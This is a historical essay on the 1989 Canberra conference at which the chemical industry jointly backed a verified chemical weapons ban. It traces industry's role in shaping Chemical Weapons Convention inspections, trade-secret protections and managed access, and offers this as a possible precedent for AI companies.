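# The 1989 Canberra conference against chemical weapons: how industry came to support inspections, and what that offers as a precedent for AI companies

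## Why a ban on chemical weapons needed the chemical industry

The Government-Industry Conference against Chemical Weapons took place in Canberra from 18 to 22 September 1989. Officials from 66 states met representatives of the world's chemical industry, and the industry jointly declared its support for a verified global ban on chemical weapons for the first time. Diplomats in Geneva were already negotiating such a ban, and they finished the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1992. It opened for signature in January 1993 and came into force in April 1997. Under the convention, inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague visit civilian chemical plants as well as military sites. The chemical industry accepted international inspection even though it had valuable trade secrets, and it helped work out the procedure, which makes the case a possible precedent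 for AI companies.

### From banning use to banning production

The older law, the Geneva Protocol of 1925, is much narrower. It forbids the use of poison gas in war, but it does not stop states from developing, making, stockpiling or selling the weapons. *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (Bernauer, 1990), a guide to the Geneva talks from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, traces this gap to the 1925 negotiations. The United States first proposed a ban on exporting chemical weapons. Many governments objected that this would favour the countries already able to make them, and that export controls would be hard or impossible to carry out. A ban on production also had too little support, so the delegates settled for a ban on use. Some 40 states later attached reservations that let them respond to a gas attack with gas.

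Iraq's war with Iran in the 1980s exposed the weakness of this arrangement. Iraq had been a party to the Protocol since 1931. In 1984 a team of United Nations experts found that mustard gas, and probably the nerve agent tabun, had been used against Iranian troops, but did not name the state responsible. The attacks continued as the UN sent further missions, and some were on Kurdish civilians, most notoriously at Halabja in March 1988. The Security Council condemned the use of chemical weapons in resolutions that May and August.

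Iraq had bought some of what it needed for chemical weapons from ordinary companies. In the 1980s a Belgian subsidiary of the American firm Phillips Petroleum delivered thiodiglycol to Iraq, according to *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, a brief against the treaty by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank. Manufacturers use thiodiglycol in inks and dyes, but it is also an ingredient of mustard gas. Many chemicals are dual-use in this way, meaning that they have civilian uses but could also be used in weapons. Most of the chemicals that worried export officials in the late 1980s went into pesticides and insecticides.

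A plant at Rabta in Libya raised the same worry about equipment and know-how. The United States accused Libya of building a chemical weapons factory there, largely with Western equipment, and the affair had political consequences in the countries whose firms had supplied it. A study in the Brussels peace-research series Vredesonderzoek traced one supply line from the firm Imhausen Chemie through Antwerp to Rabta. How far chemical weapons had spread by then is uncertain. Meselson's *We Can End the Threat of Poison Gas Now* cites the CIA director's statement to Congress that as many as 20 countries might be developing them. Bernauer warns that most such allegations came from intelligence services and that nobody could check them. But the ability to make chemical weapons was clearly spreading, because a country that acquired a modern chemical industry also acquired much of the means to make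 nerve agents.

### Why inspectors had to enter civilian plants

Dual-use chemicals make a ban on producing chemical weapons hard to enforce from a distance. A chemical weapons factory has much the same features as a peaceful chemical plant, so Western governments argued that satellites could not detect a breach. Inspectors would have to go inside the plants. The Canadian Government's *Systems Study of an International Verification Organization on Chemical Weapons* (1987) therefore included the civilian chemical industry among the places inspectors would visit, along with weapons stockpiles, weapons factories and the sites where states would destroy their weapons.

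In the mid-1980s, the Soviet Union and its allies proposed banning all commercial production of methyl-phosphorus compounds, a family of chemicals used to make certain nerve agents. Western countries refused because a ban would interfere too much with legitimate business. But if companies were going to keep making and selling such chemicals, a treaty needed a way to check where they went. Sweden suggested sorting the relevant chemicals into three categories by the risk they posed, and setting declarations, production limits and inspections to match each category. The Convention's three lists, or schedules, descend from that idea, and a chemical on one of them is called a scheduled chemical.

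The negotiations took place in the Conference on Disarmament, a body of 40 states that met in Geneva for about six months a year. It decided everything by consensus, so any member could hold up a provision. The delegates worked from a draft treaty called the rolling text, which they updated at the end of each session. Disputed wording could go in brackets, and reservations went into footnotes. The structure came from a draft that US Vice President George Bush brought to Geneva in 1984. In *Implementing A Global Chemical Weapons Convention*, Meselson describes what he considers the easier part of that draft: states would declare their weapons and weapons factories, international inspectors would check the declarations on site, and destruction would follow.

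The talks produced two kinds of inspection. A routine inspection is a planned check of a site that a state has declared, and it implies no suspicion. A challenge inspection takes place at short notice because one member state suspects another of a breach. In *Inspections on Request*, Cooper (1990), writing as technical adviser to the British delegation, recalls that negotiators first thought of challenge inspections as dramatic measures of last resort. For companies, routine inspections would be a regular burden on plants that handled scheduled chemicals, while a challenge inspection might never happen but could in principle take place at a site that had nothing to declare.

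The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about how far challenge inspections should reach into private business. The American draft gave a state 48 hours' notice and no right to refuse, but at first it applied this rule only to government facilities. In 1986 the United States extended it to private facilities that supplied a government. The drafters let states turn inspectors away from other private sites, with the US Constitution's ban on unreasonable searches in mind. Soviet diplomats complained that it was unclear which facilities the American rules covered, and wanted them to cover every private plant, including those that American multinationals owned abroad.

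### The Soviet shift of 1987

Until then, the main obstacle had been Soviet resistance to international inspection. Through the 1970s, the Soviet Union held that each state should be the principal judge of its own compliance. In 1982 it made a first concession by accepting regular international inspection of the destruction of stockpiles. But it still would not let inspectors check that civilian industry was making no weapons, and it insisted on a right to refuse when an inspection was requested.

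The Soviet position changed quickly in 1987. In February the Soviet Union agreed to disclose the locations of its stockpiles once the treaty was in force, and to let inspectors in. In March it admitted for the first time that it had chemical weapons. In August its foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, accepted challenge inspections at short notice without a right of refusal. A British compromise had made this easier by allowing a challenged state to offer alternatives to full access, such as taking samples around the site. Soviet negotiators soon accepted the stricter American version. In early October the Soviet Union showed about 130 representatives of 51 states around its chemical weapons facility at Shikhany.

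Bernauer attributes the change mainly to internal developments in the Soviet Union and its allies. The Federation of American Scientists, a research and advocacy group, reported in December 1987 that the Soviets had accepted every major provision of the American verification plan of 1984. The United States had proposed some of these provisions expecting the Soviets to reject them, and their acceptance set off an intense debate in the American military and intelligence services.

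Once the two blocs had largely settled the principle of intrusive inspection, delegates in Geneva began to turn from military questions to what they called industrial ones, meaning the checks on civilian plants. Checks were usually considered sufficient if inspectors could detect a militarily significant violation, but states differed on the military value of chemical weapons and on the threats they faced, so they could not agree on how large a quantity was significant. Some experts thought that a complete ban could never be verifiable. Others worried about what information inspectors would take away from the plants.

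### What the industry said in 1987

The industry took up the subject late. Bernauer's explanation is that a treaty had suddenly become achievable, and the dates fit. On 12 October 1987, two months after Shevardnadze's announcement and a week after the visit to Shikhany, the board of the Chemical Manufacturers Association (CMA) took a position. The CMA was the main American trade body, and its members accounted for about 90 per cent of US chemical manufacturing.

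Its board announced support for the treaty. It urged the US government to press for measures to protect confidential commercial information during inspections, and it opposed any expansion of the proposed checks to ensure civilian industry made no weapons. It also said that a foolproof system of routine inspection was not feasible.

If no routine system can catch every cheat, adding more routine checks at civilian plants may cost a good deal and improve security only a little, which is presumably what the board had in mind. But a sceptic could take the same premise as a reason to have no treaty, and a government worried about cheating could take it as a reason to look for additional kinds of inspection. Britain and West Germany did the latter in 1989, when they proposed extra procedures for plants that could make chemical weapons but fell outside the rules on declaration and monitoring. The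 discussion of these proposals in Geneva was inconclusive. So the CMA's endorsement in 1987 covered a treaty with roughly the inspections then in the draft, but not everything that some governments thought the treaty needed.

CEFIC, the federation of European chemical associations, issued a statement on 7 December 1987. Its views and those of the Japan Chemical Industry Association were similar to the CMA's. Bernauer recommends Kyle Olson's article in *Arms Control Today* as a guide to what the Western industry thought by 1989. The article's title, *The U.S. Chemical Industry Can Live With a Chemical Weapons Convention*, suggests that the industry accepted the idea without much enthusiasm.

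### Costs and gains

Companies would have to file reports on the scheduled chemicals they made or used, and admit inspectors to check those reports against the plant. Their larger fear was losing trade secrets, such as the details of a process or a list of customers. Commercial success in the industry depends on research, and a company that learns how a rival runs a reaction saves itself years of work. Western governments raised this problem most often, since their private companies had the most to lose. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Industry, business support CWC*, when Fred Webber, a later president of the CMA, testified for the finished treaty in the US Senate, he said the industry had started out with many of the same concerns as the treaty's critics.

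But the industry had a poor reputation. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people, and American companies were still associated with Agent Orange, the toxic herbicide they had made for the Vietnam War. Minutes of the Chemical Manufacturers Association (1988) show that its board was concerned about the industry's reputation. In September 1988 the directors unanimously approved Responsible Care, an initiative from a Public Perception Committee, and gave it $250,000 and three staff for the rest of the financial year. They had heard a report on the chemical weapons treaty the day before. The minutes don't connect the two items, so it is only an inference, though a reasonable one, that the directors saw support for the treaty as a way to improve the industry's reputation.

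Chemical companies also faced suspicion. The Los Angeles Times' *Chemical Makers Back Effort on Arms*, a news report on the Canberra conference, linked the spread of chemical weapons over the previous decade to private sales that governments often could not control. A company that sold thiodiglycol in good faith had little except its word to defend itself with. Declarations and inspections under a treaty would at least give honest producers some outside evidence.

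Governments were meanwhile responding to the same suspicion with export controls. Since 1985 a group of Western and neutral countries had met informally to coordinate them, usually at the Australian embassy in Paris, so it became known as the Australia Group. By 1989 it had 20 members. They formally controlled nine chemicals and sent companies a warning list of more than 40. Several governments went further on their own. The United States controlled more than 40 chemicals, and West Germany and Japan had lengthened their lists. Exporters therefore faced a growing set of rules that differed from country to country. A treaty with common rules for all its members looked better, although it would bring only partial relief, because the negotiators expected it to include national export controls too. Bernauer describes these controls at length but does not name them as a reason for the industry's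 support, and his summary of the CMA's 1987 position does not mention them.

The industry's clearest gain from cooperating was influence over the rules. Once the Soviet Union had accepted intrusive inspection, companies had to reckon with a treaty, and the details that would matter most to them were still undecided. Most of the industry associations offered advice on protecting secrets, inspection protocols, methods of reporting data and the future inspection body.

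### The meetings before Canberra

Companies had no seat in the Conference on Disarmament. Under its rules, a non-governmental organisation could send a written communication, which the secretariat kept and showed to delegations on request. The industry could influence the negotiations only through national governments or separate meetings.

Both channels were in regular use from 1987. Industry experts from the United States, Canada, Western Europe and Japan met in Switzerland in each of the next three years, and industry representatives held several meetings with the negotiators in Geneva. They also met in the chemical weapons working group of Pugwash, an international organisation that brings scientists and officials together for private talks on arms control. The CMA and the US government ran a seminar on the negotiations for member companies, and governments in many countries worked with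 companies on trial inspections to rehearse the draft procedures at real plants.

According to the Chemical Manufacturers Association's minutes for September 1988, Will Carpenter of Monsanto, who chaired its working group on the treaty, told the board that cooperation with the Canadian, Japanese and European associations had been productive. It had led to agreement in four areas, which the minutes do not list. The group was preparing a trial inspection of several American facilities and might need more plants. It had also briefed the staffs of both presidential candidates, George Bush and Michael Dukakis. Carpenter thought progress was slow but a treaty was possible within four years, which proved almost exactly right. The agenda allotted the item fifteen minutes. Most of the directors evidently considered the treaty a minor matter and were content to leave it to a few specialists.

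By then, negotiators in Geneva were already discussing the CMA's main request, the protection of secrets. A report of the Conference on Disarmament from this period contains guidelines for handling confidential information and a model agreement for inspections at plants that make, process or consume scheduled chemicals. In 1989 the negotiators agreed to gather the provisions on confidentiality into a separate annex. The companies were not solely responsible for this, since Western governments had their own reasons to guard their industries' secrets, and France made the proposal that moved the discussion forward that year.

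From 26 to 30 June 1989 the American, Canadian, European, Japanese and Australian chemical industry associations met in Geneva, first among themselves and then with delegations to the Conference on Disarmament. Such contacts gave governments technical advice. Bernauer thought they could also make it easier to get the treaty through national parliaments, because an industry that had helped to work out the inspections was less likely to lobby against them.

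## What happened at the Canberra conference

### From export controls to the treaty

When the five industry associations met in Geneva in June 1989, Australia was preparing a much larger meeting and had just changed that meeting's subject. US Secretary of State James Baker had announced the conference on 6 March, at arms control talks in Vienna, after discussions with Australia's foreign minister, Gareth Evans. Governments and chemical companies were originally to discuss the growing trade in chemical weapons ingredients and technology. In a press release the same day, Evans described the topic as trade in feedstocks, plants and equipment that could be used to make the weapons.

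Australia and the United States both belonged to the Australia Group, and many non-aligned states saw the plan as a push for export controls. Export controls had already caused disagreement in January, when 149 states met in Paris to reaffirm the Geneva Protocol. The delegates called by consensus for an early and complete ban, but most of the non-aligned states criticised export controls as discriminatory. The final document covered this disagreement with a vague phrase about the risk that chemical weapons would be used as long as they "remain and are spread".

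In May, Pakistan's ambassador to the United Nations in Geneva objected in *Some Particular Concerns of Developing Countries* (Kamal, 1989) that developing countries feared a treaty with two classes of member. Developed countries would keep their capacity and stockpiles, with a kind of official approval, while the rest would only promise not to acquire any. Developing countries also feared that controls would cut them off from ordinary chemical technology, because the methods for making weapons and industrial chemicals are so similar.

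Western governments replied that the controls were temporary. In July William Waldegrave, a British Foreign Office minister, told Parliament that Britain had nothing against peaceful chemical industries in the Third World, and that Britain and other producers had imposed their controls pending a comprehensive ban (Hansard, 1989). This could reassure only governments that expected the ban to come soon and the controls to end with it. Some suspected that the controls would become a substitute for the treaty.

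According to Bernauer, Baker's announcement got a lukewarm response. Several governments saw no need for a second conference so soon after Paris, but the main difficulty was the new conference's purpose, and there was a risk that some states would boycott it. Evans therefore recast it as the Government-Industry Conference against Chemical Weapons. On 13 June he told the Conference on Disarmament that the meeting would draw the attention of governments and industry to the problem of chemical weapons and support the negotiations in Geneva.

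On 17 August the Group of 21, the neutral and non-aligned members of the Conference on Disarmament, still warned that the conference in Canberra must not set up any alternative or parallel approach to the Geneva talks. The group, which included India, Brazil, Iran and Pakistan, also opposed any restriction that might hamper the growth of chemical industries or the transfer of technology for peaceful purposes. Australia had good reason to listen, since any one of these states could block the treaty in Geneva.

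McCormack describes events differently in a later Australian account, *Some Australian Efforts to Promote Chemical Weapons Non-Proliferation and Disarmament*. He writes that Australia noticed that nobody had substantially involved the international chemical industry in preparations for the treaty, so it offered to host a conference, and the idea gained widespread support. McCormack mentions neither the original theme nor the objections to it. He says his article concentrates on Australian initiatives, and he was close to some of them. The historian David Lee, in Pearls and Irritations' *The Australia Group at 40*, lists him as legal adviser to the team that Evans later assembled to work on the treaty.

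Bernauer's account of the conference's origin is the better one, because it draws on Baker's statement and Evans's own press release from March. But McCormack has a point about the gap. The companies that had been advising the negotiators since 1987 came from a handful of rich countries, and firms in countries such as India and Brazil, which were building up modern chemical industries, were not involved. Industry was also in the plan from the start, and in June Evans changed only what governments wanted to discuss with the companies.

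### Who came

Citing the official directory of delegations, McCormack puts attendance at 66 states and four international organisations. The Los Angeles Times reported 70 governments, and Australia's prime minister, Bob Hawke (1989), gave 65 in a press release the following week. The newspaper also reported that the industry delegates represented 95 per cent of the world's chemical producers, but did not explain the calculation.

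Libya and Syria boycotted the meeting. Both were suspected of having or developing chemical weapons, and they depended largely on foreign suppliers for the ingredients, so a change in the suppliers' behaviour could still affect them. Iran and Iraq, which had ended their war a year earlier, took part.

The spread of chemical weapons still came up at the conference, despite the new title. On the second day an American official, Richard Clarke, told a news conference in Canberra that 21 or 22 countries had stocks of chemical weapons. At the meeting, North Korea proposed a zone free of them on the Korean peninsula.

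In *Speech at Opening Dinner Government/Industry Conference Against Chemical Weapons, Canberra*, Prime Minister Hawke (1989) told the companies that they had nothing to fear from a treaty and more to fear from having none. Without one, he argued, legitimate businesses were more likely to fall under suspicion and honest traders to suffer discrimination. With credible verification, companies could make and sell chemicals freely for any legitimate civil purpose. He also reminded them that the public increasingly held industries to account for their effects, most visibly on the environment.

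After Rabta, the point about suspicion was strong. But Hawke offered nothing specific on the cost of inspections or the protection of trade secrets, which worried the companies more. Delegates discussed both subjects during the week. They went through the draft inspection procedures, the handling of confidential information, the destruction of stockpiles and weapons factories, and the structure of the future inspection organisation, including its relations with the national authority in each country.

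### The industry statement

The industry representatives announced their seven-point statement on Wednesday 20 September, two days before the conference closed. According to the Los Angeles Times, it came out of months of private negotiation among the American, European, Japanese and Australian industries. Tom Reynolds, the chief Australian industry delegate, said the global industry had never before made a joint statement on anything.

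Much of it was general support. The representatives expressed their "unequivocal abhorrence of chemical warfare" and called on the negotiators to settle their remaining differences. They said the only solution was a global, comprehensive and effectively verifiable ban, together with the destruction of all stockpiles and weapons factories. None of this required much of a chemical company, because governments held the stockpiles and had to settle the differences themselves.

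The representatives also promised to work actively with governments to achieve the ban and to continue the dialogue to prepare for the treaty's entry into force. Their most definite promise was to set up an international chemical industry forum in Geneva, because anyone could check later whether it had met. The forum would give the negotiators practical advice and later help carry out the treaty. It would replace the informal arrangements among the Western and Japanese associations and include companies from developing countries.

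The industry committed itself to less on inspections. It accepted them in principle by asking for an effectively verifiable treaty, but neither Bernauer nor the Los Angeles Times reports anything in the statement about how often inspectors could come, how much notice they would give or what they could see. The newspaper reported that the major producers had been divided over the proposed inspections, and a joint statement in general terms does not prove that they had stopped disagreeing. Neither account suggests that the CMA had dropped its 1987 objection to more extensive routine checks.

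The last obstacle to agreement was the developing countries' worry that a ban would hold back their economies. The final wording largely addressed this concern. The industry promised to help prepare for a treaty that would keep the chemical trade "free and non-discriminatory" and let countries acquire the technology they needed to develop. These terms were close to what the Group of 21 had demanded a month earlier. The group had likewise called a comprehensive ban the only effective solution.

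The Western companies could easily concede this principle to the developing countries, because they sold chemicals and chemical plants, and export controls cost them sales. The concession was more awkward for their governments, which ran the controls, but it did not bind them, and they went on extending the controls. In 1989 the Australia Group's members had formally agreed to control only nine chemicals. By December 1991, McCormack reports, Australia required an export licence for all 50 chemicals then on the group's list and for nine others.

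Iraq's participation is a reason not to read too much into the statement. The Los Angeles Times counts both Iran and Iraq among the parties to it, so Iraqi delegates could join a declaration of abhorrence of chemical warfare eighteen months after Halabja, while Iraq kept its weapons. In 1991, after the Gulf War, the United Nations had to set up a special commission to find and destroy them. A delegation evidently risked very little by joining the statement. A Western trade association had more to lose by breaking its word, since it had to deal with its own government and press.

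### Voluntary checks on exports

The subject Evans had dropped in June came back at the conference in another form. Industry associations from the United States, Britain, West Germany, France, Italy, Switzerland and Japan said they had introduced, or were about to introduce, arrangements to monitor themselves. All seven countries belonged to the Australia Group.

Bernauer describes the American programme in most detail. The CMA announced that its 175 member companies would review their export procedures, teach employees about chemical weapons and keep records of all their exports of sensitive chemicals. They would also work out ways to judge whether a customer wanted a chemical for a peaceful purpose, and report suspicious orders and inquiries to the government. A hotline would connect the companies with officials.

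This kind of programme can help when a buyer deceives an honest seller. A sales clerk who gets a large order for thiodiglycol from an unfamiliar trading company may not know that the chemical has a military use, and training and a telephone number to call could make a real difference. The programme does much less about a seller who knows what the customer is doing, such as Imhausen Chemie, the West German firm that supplied the Rabta plant. Such a firm was unlikely to report itself, because the programme was voluntary, each company decided for itself what was suspicious, and nobody from outside would check its records.

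Self-monitoring also appealed to the companies because they could show good faith without letting outsiders into their plants. Non-aligned governments could tolerate it more easily than new official controls, because no state was formally refusing to sell them anything. But a chemical company that turned away an order from a developing country could have the same effect as a refused licence. The associations had therefore moved towards what Baker originally wanted, while their joint statement promised free and non-discriminatory trade. These positions were compatible only if companies could tell from an order whether it was for a weapons programme or a pesticide factory.

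### What the conference added

An obvious objection to giving the Canberra conference much weight is that the American, European and Japanese industry associations had consented to the treaty, with conditions, two years earlier. Together they represented most of the companies with valuable secrets to lose.

Industry groups in a few rich countries had made their earlier statements separately. At Canberra, the industry took a joint public position in front of 66 governments, with companies from developing countries among its supporters. This made it harder for a government that opposed inspections to claim it was defending its industry. An association that later fought the treaty would have to explain why it had changed its position. The planned forum would also give companies outside the West a regular way to take part.

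These gains are real, but they mostly concern the politics of the treaty rather than its contents. The timing makes this fairly clear, because the Conference on Disarmament had finished its 1989 session before the delegates met in Canberra. In that session it had already set up the annex on confidential information, added a protocol on inspection procedures to its report and reviewed the results of trial inspections in many countries. This work cannot be credited to the Canberra conference, though industry had contributed to it through its earlier meetings.

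The 1989 session had made no significant progress on the big political questions, such as challenge inspections and the order in which states would destroy their stockpiles. The industry had an interest in challenge inspections but little say over either question. Lee writes that Evans held the conference to break the impasse in the negotiations. If that was the aim, the conference failed. McCormack says that a fifth of the draft was still in brackets or footnotes when Australia proposed its own complete text in March 1992. His list of the conference's achievements includes the industry's support and its closer contact with the negotiators, but he lists no provision that changed as a result.

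The effect of the Canberra conference is also hard to separate from that of other events that month. In his press release of 26 September, Hawke called the conference one of three significant advances in about a week. On 22 and 23 September the American and Soviet foreign ministers met in Wyoming and signed an agreement to exchange data on their chemical weapons and test ways of verifying it. On 25 September President Bush proposed deep cuts in both countries' stockpiles at the United Nations. Hawke hoped that negotiators could settle the remaining issues within a year, but they took three.

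In October, the press reported that the US administration had decided in mid-September to seek permission to keep producing chemical weapons after the treaty came into force, so that it could complete a new generation of them. The idea threatened a long-standing consensus in Geneva. American officials were asking chemical companies to support a complete ban during the same weeks that their government was reportedly seeking an exception to it. The industry's support could make a treaty easier to write and ratify, but it gave the companies no control over what governments did with their own weapons.

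## How companies helped shape the inspections

### Rehearsals at working plants

The companies' knowledge was most useful in working out what inspectors should do inside a chemical plant. Governments reported the results of their trial inspections to Geneva. Australia reported one as early as June 1986, according to the catalogue of CBW Events, a documentary archive. In *The Chemical Weapons Convention: Effects on the U.S. Chemical Industry* (1993), the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment counted more than 200 trial inspections held by the time the treaty was finished, at government sites as well as factories.

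The first American trial took place in February 1989 at an Akzo plant in Gallipolis Ferry, West Virginia. Akzo volunteered, and government officials spent three days there under an agreement with the CMA, as Lewis (1989) reported in *Procedures Tested for a Chemical Arms Ban*. The plant made a chemical that has commercial uses but can also be used to make nerve agents. Akzo estimated that the trial took 100 hours of staff time, which cost it $10,000. Industry representatives warned that this was a poor guide to the cost of real inspections, because foreign inspectors would probably follow different procedures.

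Egypt gave the Conference on Disarmament (1990) a much fuller account of its own trial inspection. The plant belonged to a state company, made small quantities of various chemicals and, by Egypt's own description, was fully capable of producing chemical weapons of all kinds. The inspectors treated an ordinary product, sodium toluene sulphonate, as if it were on the treaty's lists. They wanted to know whether production matched the company's records and whether the unit was making any listed chemical, or could make one if the operators stopped the reaction partway.

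The exercise took two days. In the first half-day the company explained its process, declared how much it had made the year before and agreed on how to take samples. The inspectors then watched a batch from start to finish. Workers added oleum, a very strong form of sulphuric acid, to toluene, neutralised the result with sodium hydroxide and dried the product. Half a tonne of toluene seemed to be missing. The inspectors attributed this to ordinary losses, which arise mostly because the reaction never runs to completion. Plant staff took samples from the reactor, the connected tanks, the raw materials, the product and the waste, and analysed them in the plant's own laboratory while the inspectors watched.

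To protect its secrets, the company let the inspectors read documents only on the premises and, as far as possible, left out details that could help a competitor copy the process. It also admitted only Egyptians.

The trial was a weak test of whether inspectors could catch a cheat. Two of the five inspectors were the company's research director and the production manager of the unit under inspection. The Egyptians stressed that the plant had little notice, but they had also agreed with its managers to start the inspection when a batch started. The trial was more useful for the problems it exposed. The Egyptians concluded that an inspector could not confirm a declaration without data on the chemical process and operating procedures, which companies want to keep secret.

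They also sent the negotiators a list of questions, and the finished treaty settled some of them. They asked whether inspectors must watch a whole batch, which can take several days, and the treaty limits a routine visit to this kind of plant to 96 hours. They asked who would pay, and companies ended up bearing their own costs of preparation. They also asked who would compensate a company for a leaked secret, which was left largely to national law. The trials as a whole helped refine the procedures, but these answers can't be credited to Egypt's alone, and Egypt refused to sign the treaty.

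### What the companies asked for

The industry forum promised at Canberra gave companies a regular channel to the negotiators, but its influence is hard to trace in the written record. The Conference on Disarmament's *Report of the Ad Hoc Committee on Chemical Weapons* (1992) lists dozens of documents, all from governments or the negotiators' own officers. Companies had to submit their ideas under someone else's name, so the evidence comes mostly from people who were involved. Will Carpenter of the CMA, who had an obvious interest in crediting industry, said good communication had helped "bring the diplomats to reality" about what would be technically sound.

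In an article published with the editorial *The CWC and the BWC* (2000), Walter Krutzsch, who took part in the negotiations, credits the industry with making the inspections flexible. Negotiators had often chosen which list to put a chemical on for practical reasons, such as the quantities in trade, and not strictly by how dangerous it was. To compensate, they let the frequency and intensity of inspections depend on the risk at each plant. Krutzsch calls this a key outcome of the industry's participation, though he adds that he is relying on memory.

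The best-documented case is a June 1991 proposal by the CMA and its foreign counterparts. They asked the negotiators to extend routine inspections to all plants capable of making chemical weapons or their ingredients, and to select plants at random. The CMA had opposed any expansion of the proposed checks in 1987, and it changed its position partly for commercial reasons. Most plants that made the listed chemicals were in Western countries, and a wider system would spread the burden to plants elsewhere. The companies also hoped that routine inspections would make challenge inspections of their plants rarer, since a challenge amounts to a public accusation. In return, they wanted procedures that protected their legitimate business interests.

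Governments had thought of something similar first. In 1989 West Germany proposed spot checks on plants chosen from a register of all chemical works, but diplomats told Lewis that this could mean several thousand inspections a year. In August 1990 Pakistan argued that such checks could become disguised challenge inspections, according to the chronology printed with Cooper's article. The companies' support in 1991 at least made it harder to argue that industry would never accept the idea.

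The negotiators then widened the inspections considerably, but less than the companies had suggested. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) gives two reasons. The US government first favoured the companies' proposal, then worried that it would bring inspectors into sensitive military sites that made or stored listed chemicals. Some developing countries also wanted narrower rules to protect their young chemical industries. Under the compromise, a site that makes more than 200 tonnes of ordinary organic chemicals a year must declare itself and can be inspected, even if it makes no listed chemicals. The declaration threshold is 30 tonnes a year for a plant making a chemical that contains phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine, which are common in chemical weapons.

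OTA also credits the forum with several provisions that limit intrusion and protect secrets, but it does not match each one to a request from companies. Some may only coincide with what companies wanted. For example, the Conference on Disarmament was working on the confidentiality rules before the forum existed.

Krutzsch goes further, writing that a few months after Canberra, the American industry contributed decisively to halting its government's programme for binary weapons, which keep two less toxic chemicals apart until shortly before or during use. If so, companies had some influence over their government's arsenal after all. But he gives no details, and in June 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stop producing chemical weapons anyway.

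### Managed access

Companies also benefited from managed access, the rules that let a site hide sensitive things if it answers the inspectors' question in another way. Much of the practical method came from British military sites. A challenge inspection could reach even a nuclear weapons store, so Britain held six practice inspections to learn how to admit inspectors without revealing secrets.

The early trial inspections went badly. Cooper recalls that inspectors had to fight for every bit of access, and grew more suspicious when a building they had struggled to enter turned out to be empty. The British then tried letting the inspectors choose which areas to see. At an air force station with nuclear weapons, the hosts let them enter any 20 per cent of the storage bunkers. The inspectors waited while staff covered sensitive features, and someone checked that nobody carried anything out.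 At a site that made nuclear weapon components, the hosts divided one building into about forty zones and let the inspectors pick up to a fifth of them. The hosts covered sensitive objects that were too small to hide anything relevant to the treaty.

A random choice of bunkers does not prove that a site has no chemical weapons, though Cooper argues that this one did, because nobody could predict it. If a host hid weapons in one of forty zones and the inspectors opened eight at random, they would miss them four times out of five. If the weapons were spread over five zones, the inspectors would find some about 69 per cent of the time. A random choice can still deter a host that has a lot to hide or would suffer badly if caught.

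In September 1990 the United States tried managed access at a civilian plant, a Monsanto herbicide factory in Luling, Louisiana. The approach suited companies, but they were not the main reason for it. American negotiators often spoke of trade secrets, but according to the Office of Technology Assessment, protecting military and intelligence sites from foreign spies was a much greater problem in the talks. The final rules give officials at an undeclared site about five days before they must grant some access. The inspection may then last up to 84 hours, unless the host government agrees to more.

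### The last months in Geneva

Australia's complete draft of 12 March 1992 offered compromises on the points still in dispute. In February, Australia had submitted a survey of its own chemical industry and a report on a trial inspection at one of the less sensitive kinds of plant. An Australian, Ron Morris, also chaired the working group on industrial inspections.

The negotiators considered other texts besides the Australian one. In May their chairman, Adolf Ritter von Wagner of Germany, issued a working paper for the final phase and revised it twice by 10 August. Twelve developing countries, including China, India, Iran and Pakistan, submitted joint papers in June on much of the treaty, including the article on civilian industry. Ten states, most of them Western, had submitted a joint paper on the plants outside the three lists. The talks ended in early September.

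The Australian draft helped break a deadlock, and McCormack reports that several representatives singled out Australia for praise at the signing ceremony. The companies' part in the draft is less clear. Australia had hosted them at Canberra and surveyed its own producers, so its diplomats knew their concerns. But this link is much looser than the one between the industry's 1991 proposal and the wider inspections that followed.

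### A thiodiglycol plant under the treaty

Suppose a company makes 400 tonnes of thiodiglycol a year for ink manufacturers. The chemical is one reaction step from mustard gas and is on Schedule 2, the middle list. A plant that makes, processes or uses more than one tonne a year must declare it. Above ten tonnes, the plant is open to routine inspection. The same thresholds apply to the company's customers.

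The company declares to its own government what it made, used, imported and exported in the past year and what it expects to do in the next, and the government passes the figures to the OPCW. If an unexpected order changes those plans, the company must report the change at least five days in advance.

On the first visit, inspectors judge how much risk the plant poses. The OPCW and the government then normally negotiate a facility agreement, with the company closely involved. The agreement sets which areas inspectors may see, which records they may check and where they may take samples. It can exclude research laboratories and unrelated production units. Later inspections come with 48 hours' notice, last up to 96 hours and take place no more than twice a year.

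The inspectors compare the records with the plant. Opening stock plus production should equal the sum of sales, use, losses and closing stock. The declarations allow an error of a few per cent, so bookkeeping alone cannot rule out a diversion. At a large plant handling 400 tonnes, a three per cent error is 12 tonnes, enough in theory to make about 15 tonnes of mustard gas.

Inspectors can also look at the equipment and ask plant staff to take samples in front of them. If the company uses a secret catalyst, it can offer samples of the raw material and the finished product but not of the mixture in between. The samples are normally analyzed on site. If the results are inconclusive, perhaps because someone has cleaned the equipment, the treaty allows inspectors to send a sample to an outside laboratory.

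Before they leave, the inspectors discuss their preliminary findings with their hosts. They have ten days to write a final report, which may contain only facts relevant to the treaty. The inspected government can add comments, and the report stays confidential.

The United States had rehearsed these steps, from the declaration to a routine inspection, at Alcolac's thiodiglycol plant in Baltimore in March 1990. Citing the American account of that trial, OTA says the facility agreement could let inspectors take random samples from undeclared vessels connected to a declared reactor, since a cheat might use those vessels to divert the chemical.

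### Costs, secrets and small companies

By 1993 the large American producers supported the treaty but still worried about the cost of inspections. The Defense Department estimated that preparing a very large site with highly secret work for an inspection could cost $200,000 to $500,000. The Office of Technology Assessment thought such figures might be exaggerated, because some costs would arise only once and companies would get better at hosting inspectors.

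Companies also still feared for their trade secrets, because inspection teams would include people from rival countries, who might be tempted to collect more information than they needed. OTA took the risk seriously but thought inspections might add only slightly to it, since a company that wanted to spy on a competitor had many other ways to do so. It also thought good preparation, such as covering sensitive equipment, could keep the risk under control.

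The treaty was harder on small companies. Many of them make batches to order and cannot predict next year's output, so they would have to amend their declarations often. Most had not followed the negotiations. When the US government invited 2,400 companies to seminars on the treaty in early 1993, 110 took part. The companies that helped write the rules were mainly big firms, which already had staff to deal with regulators.

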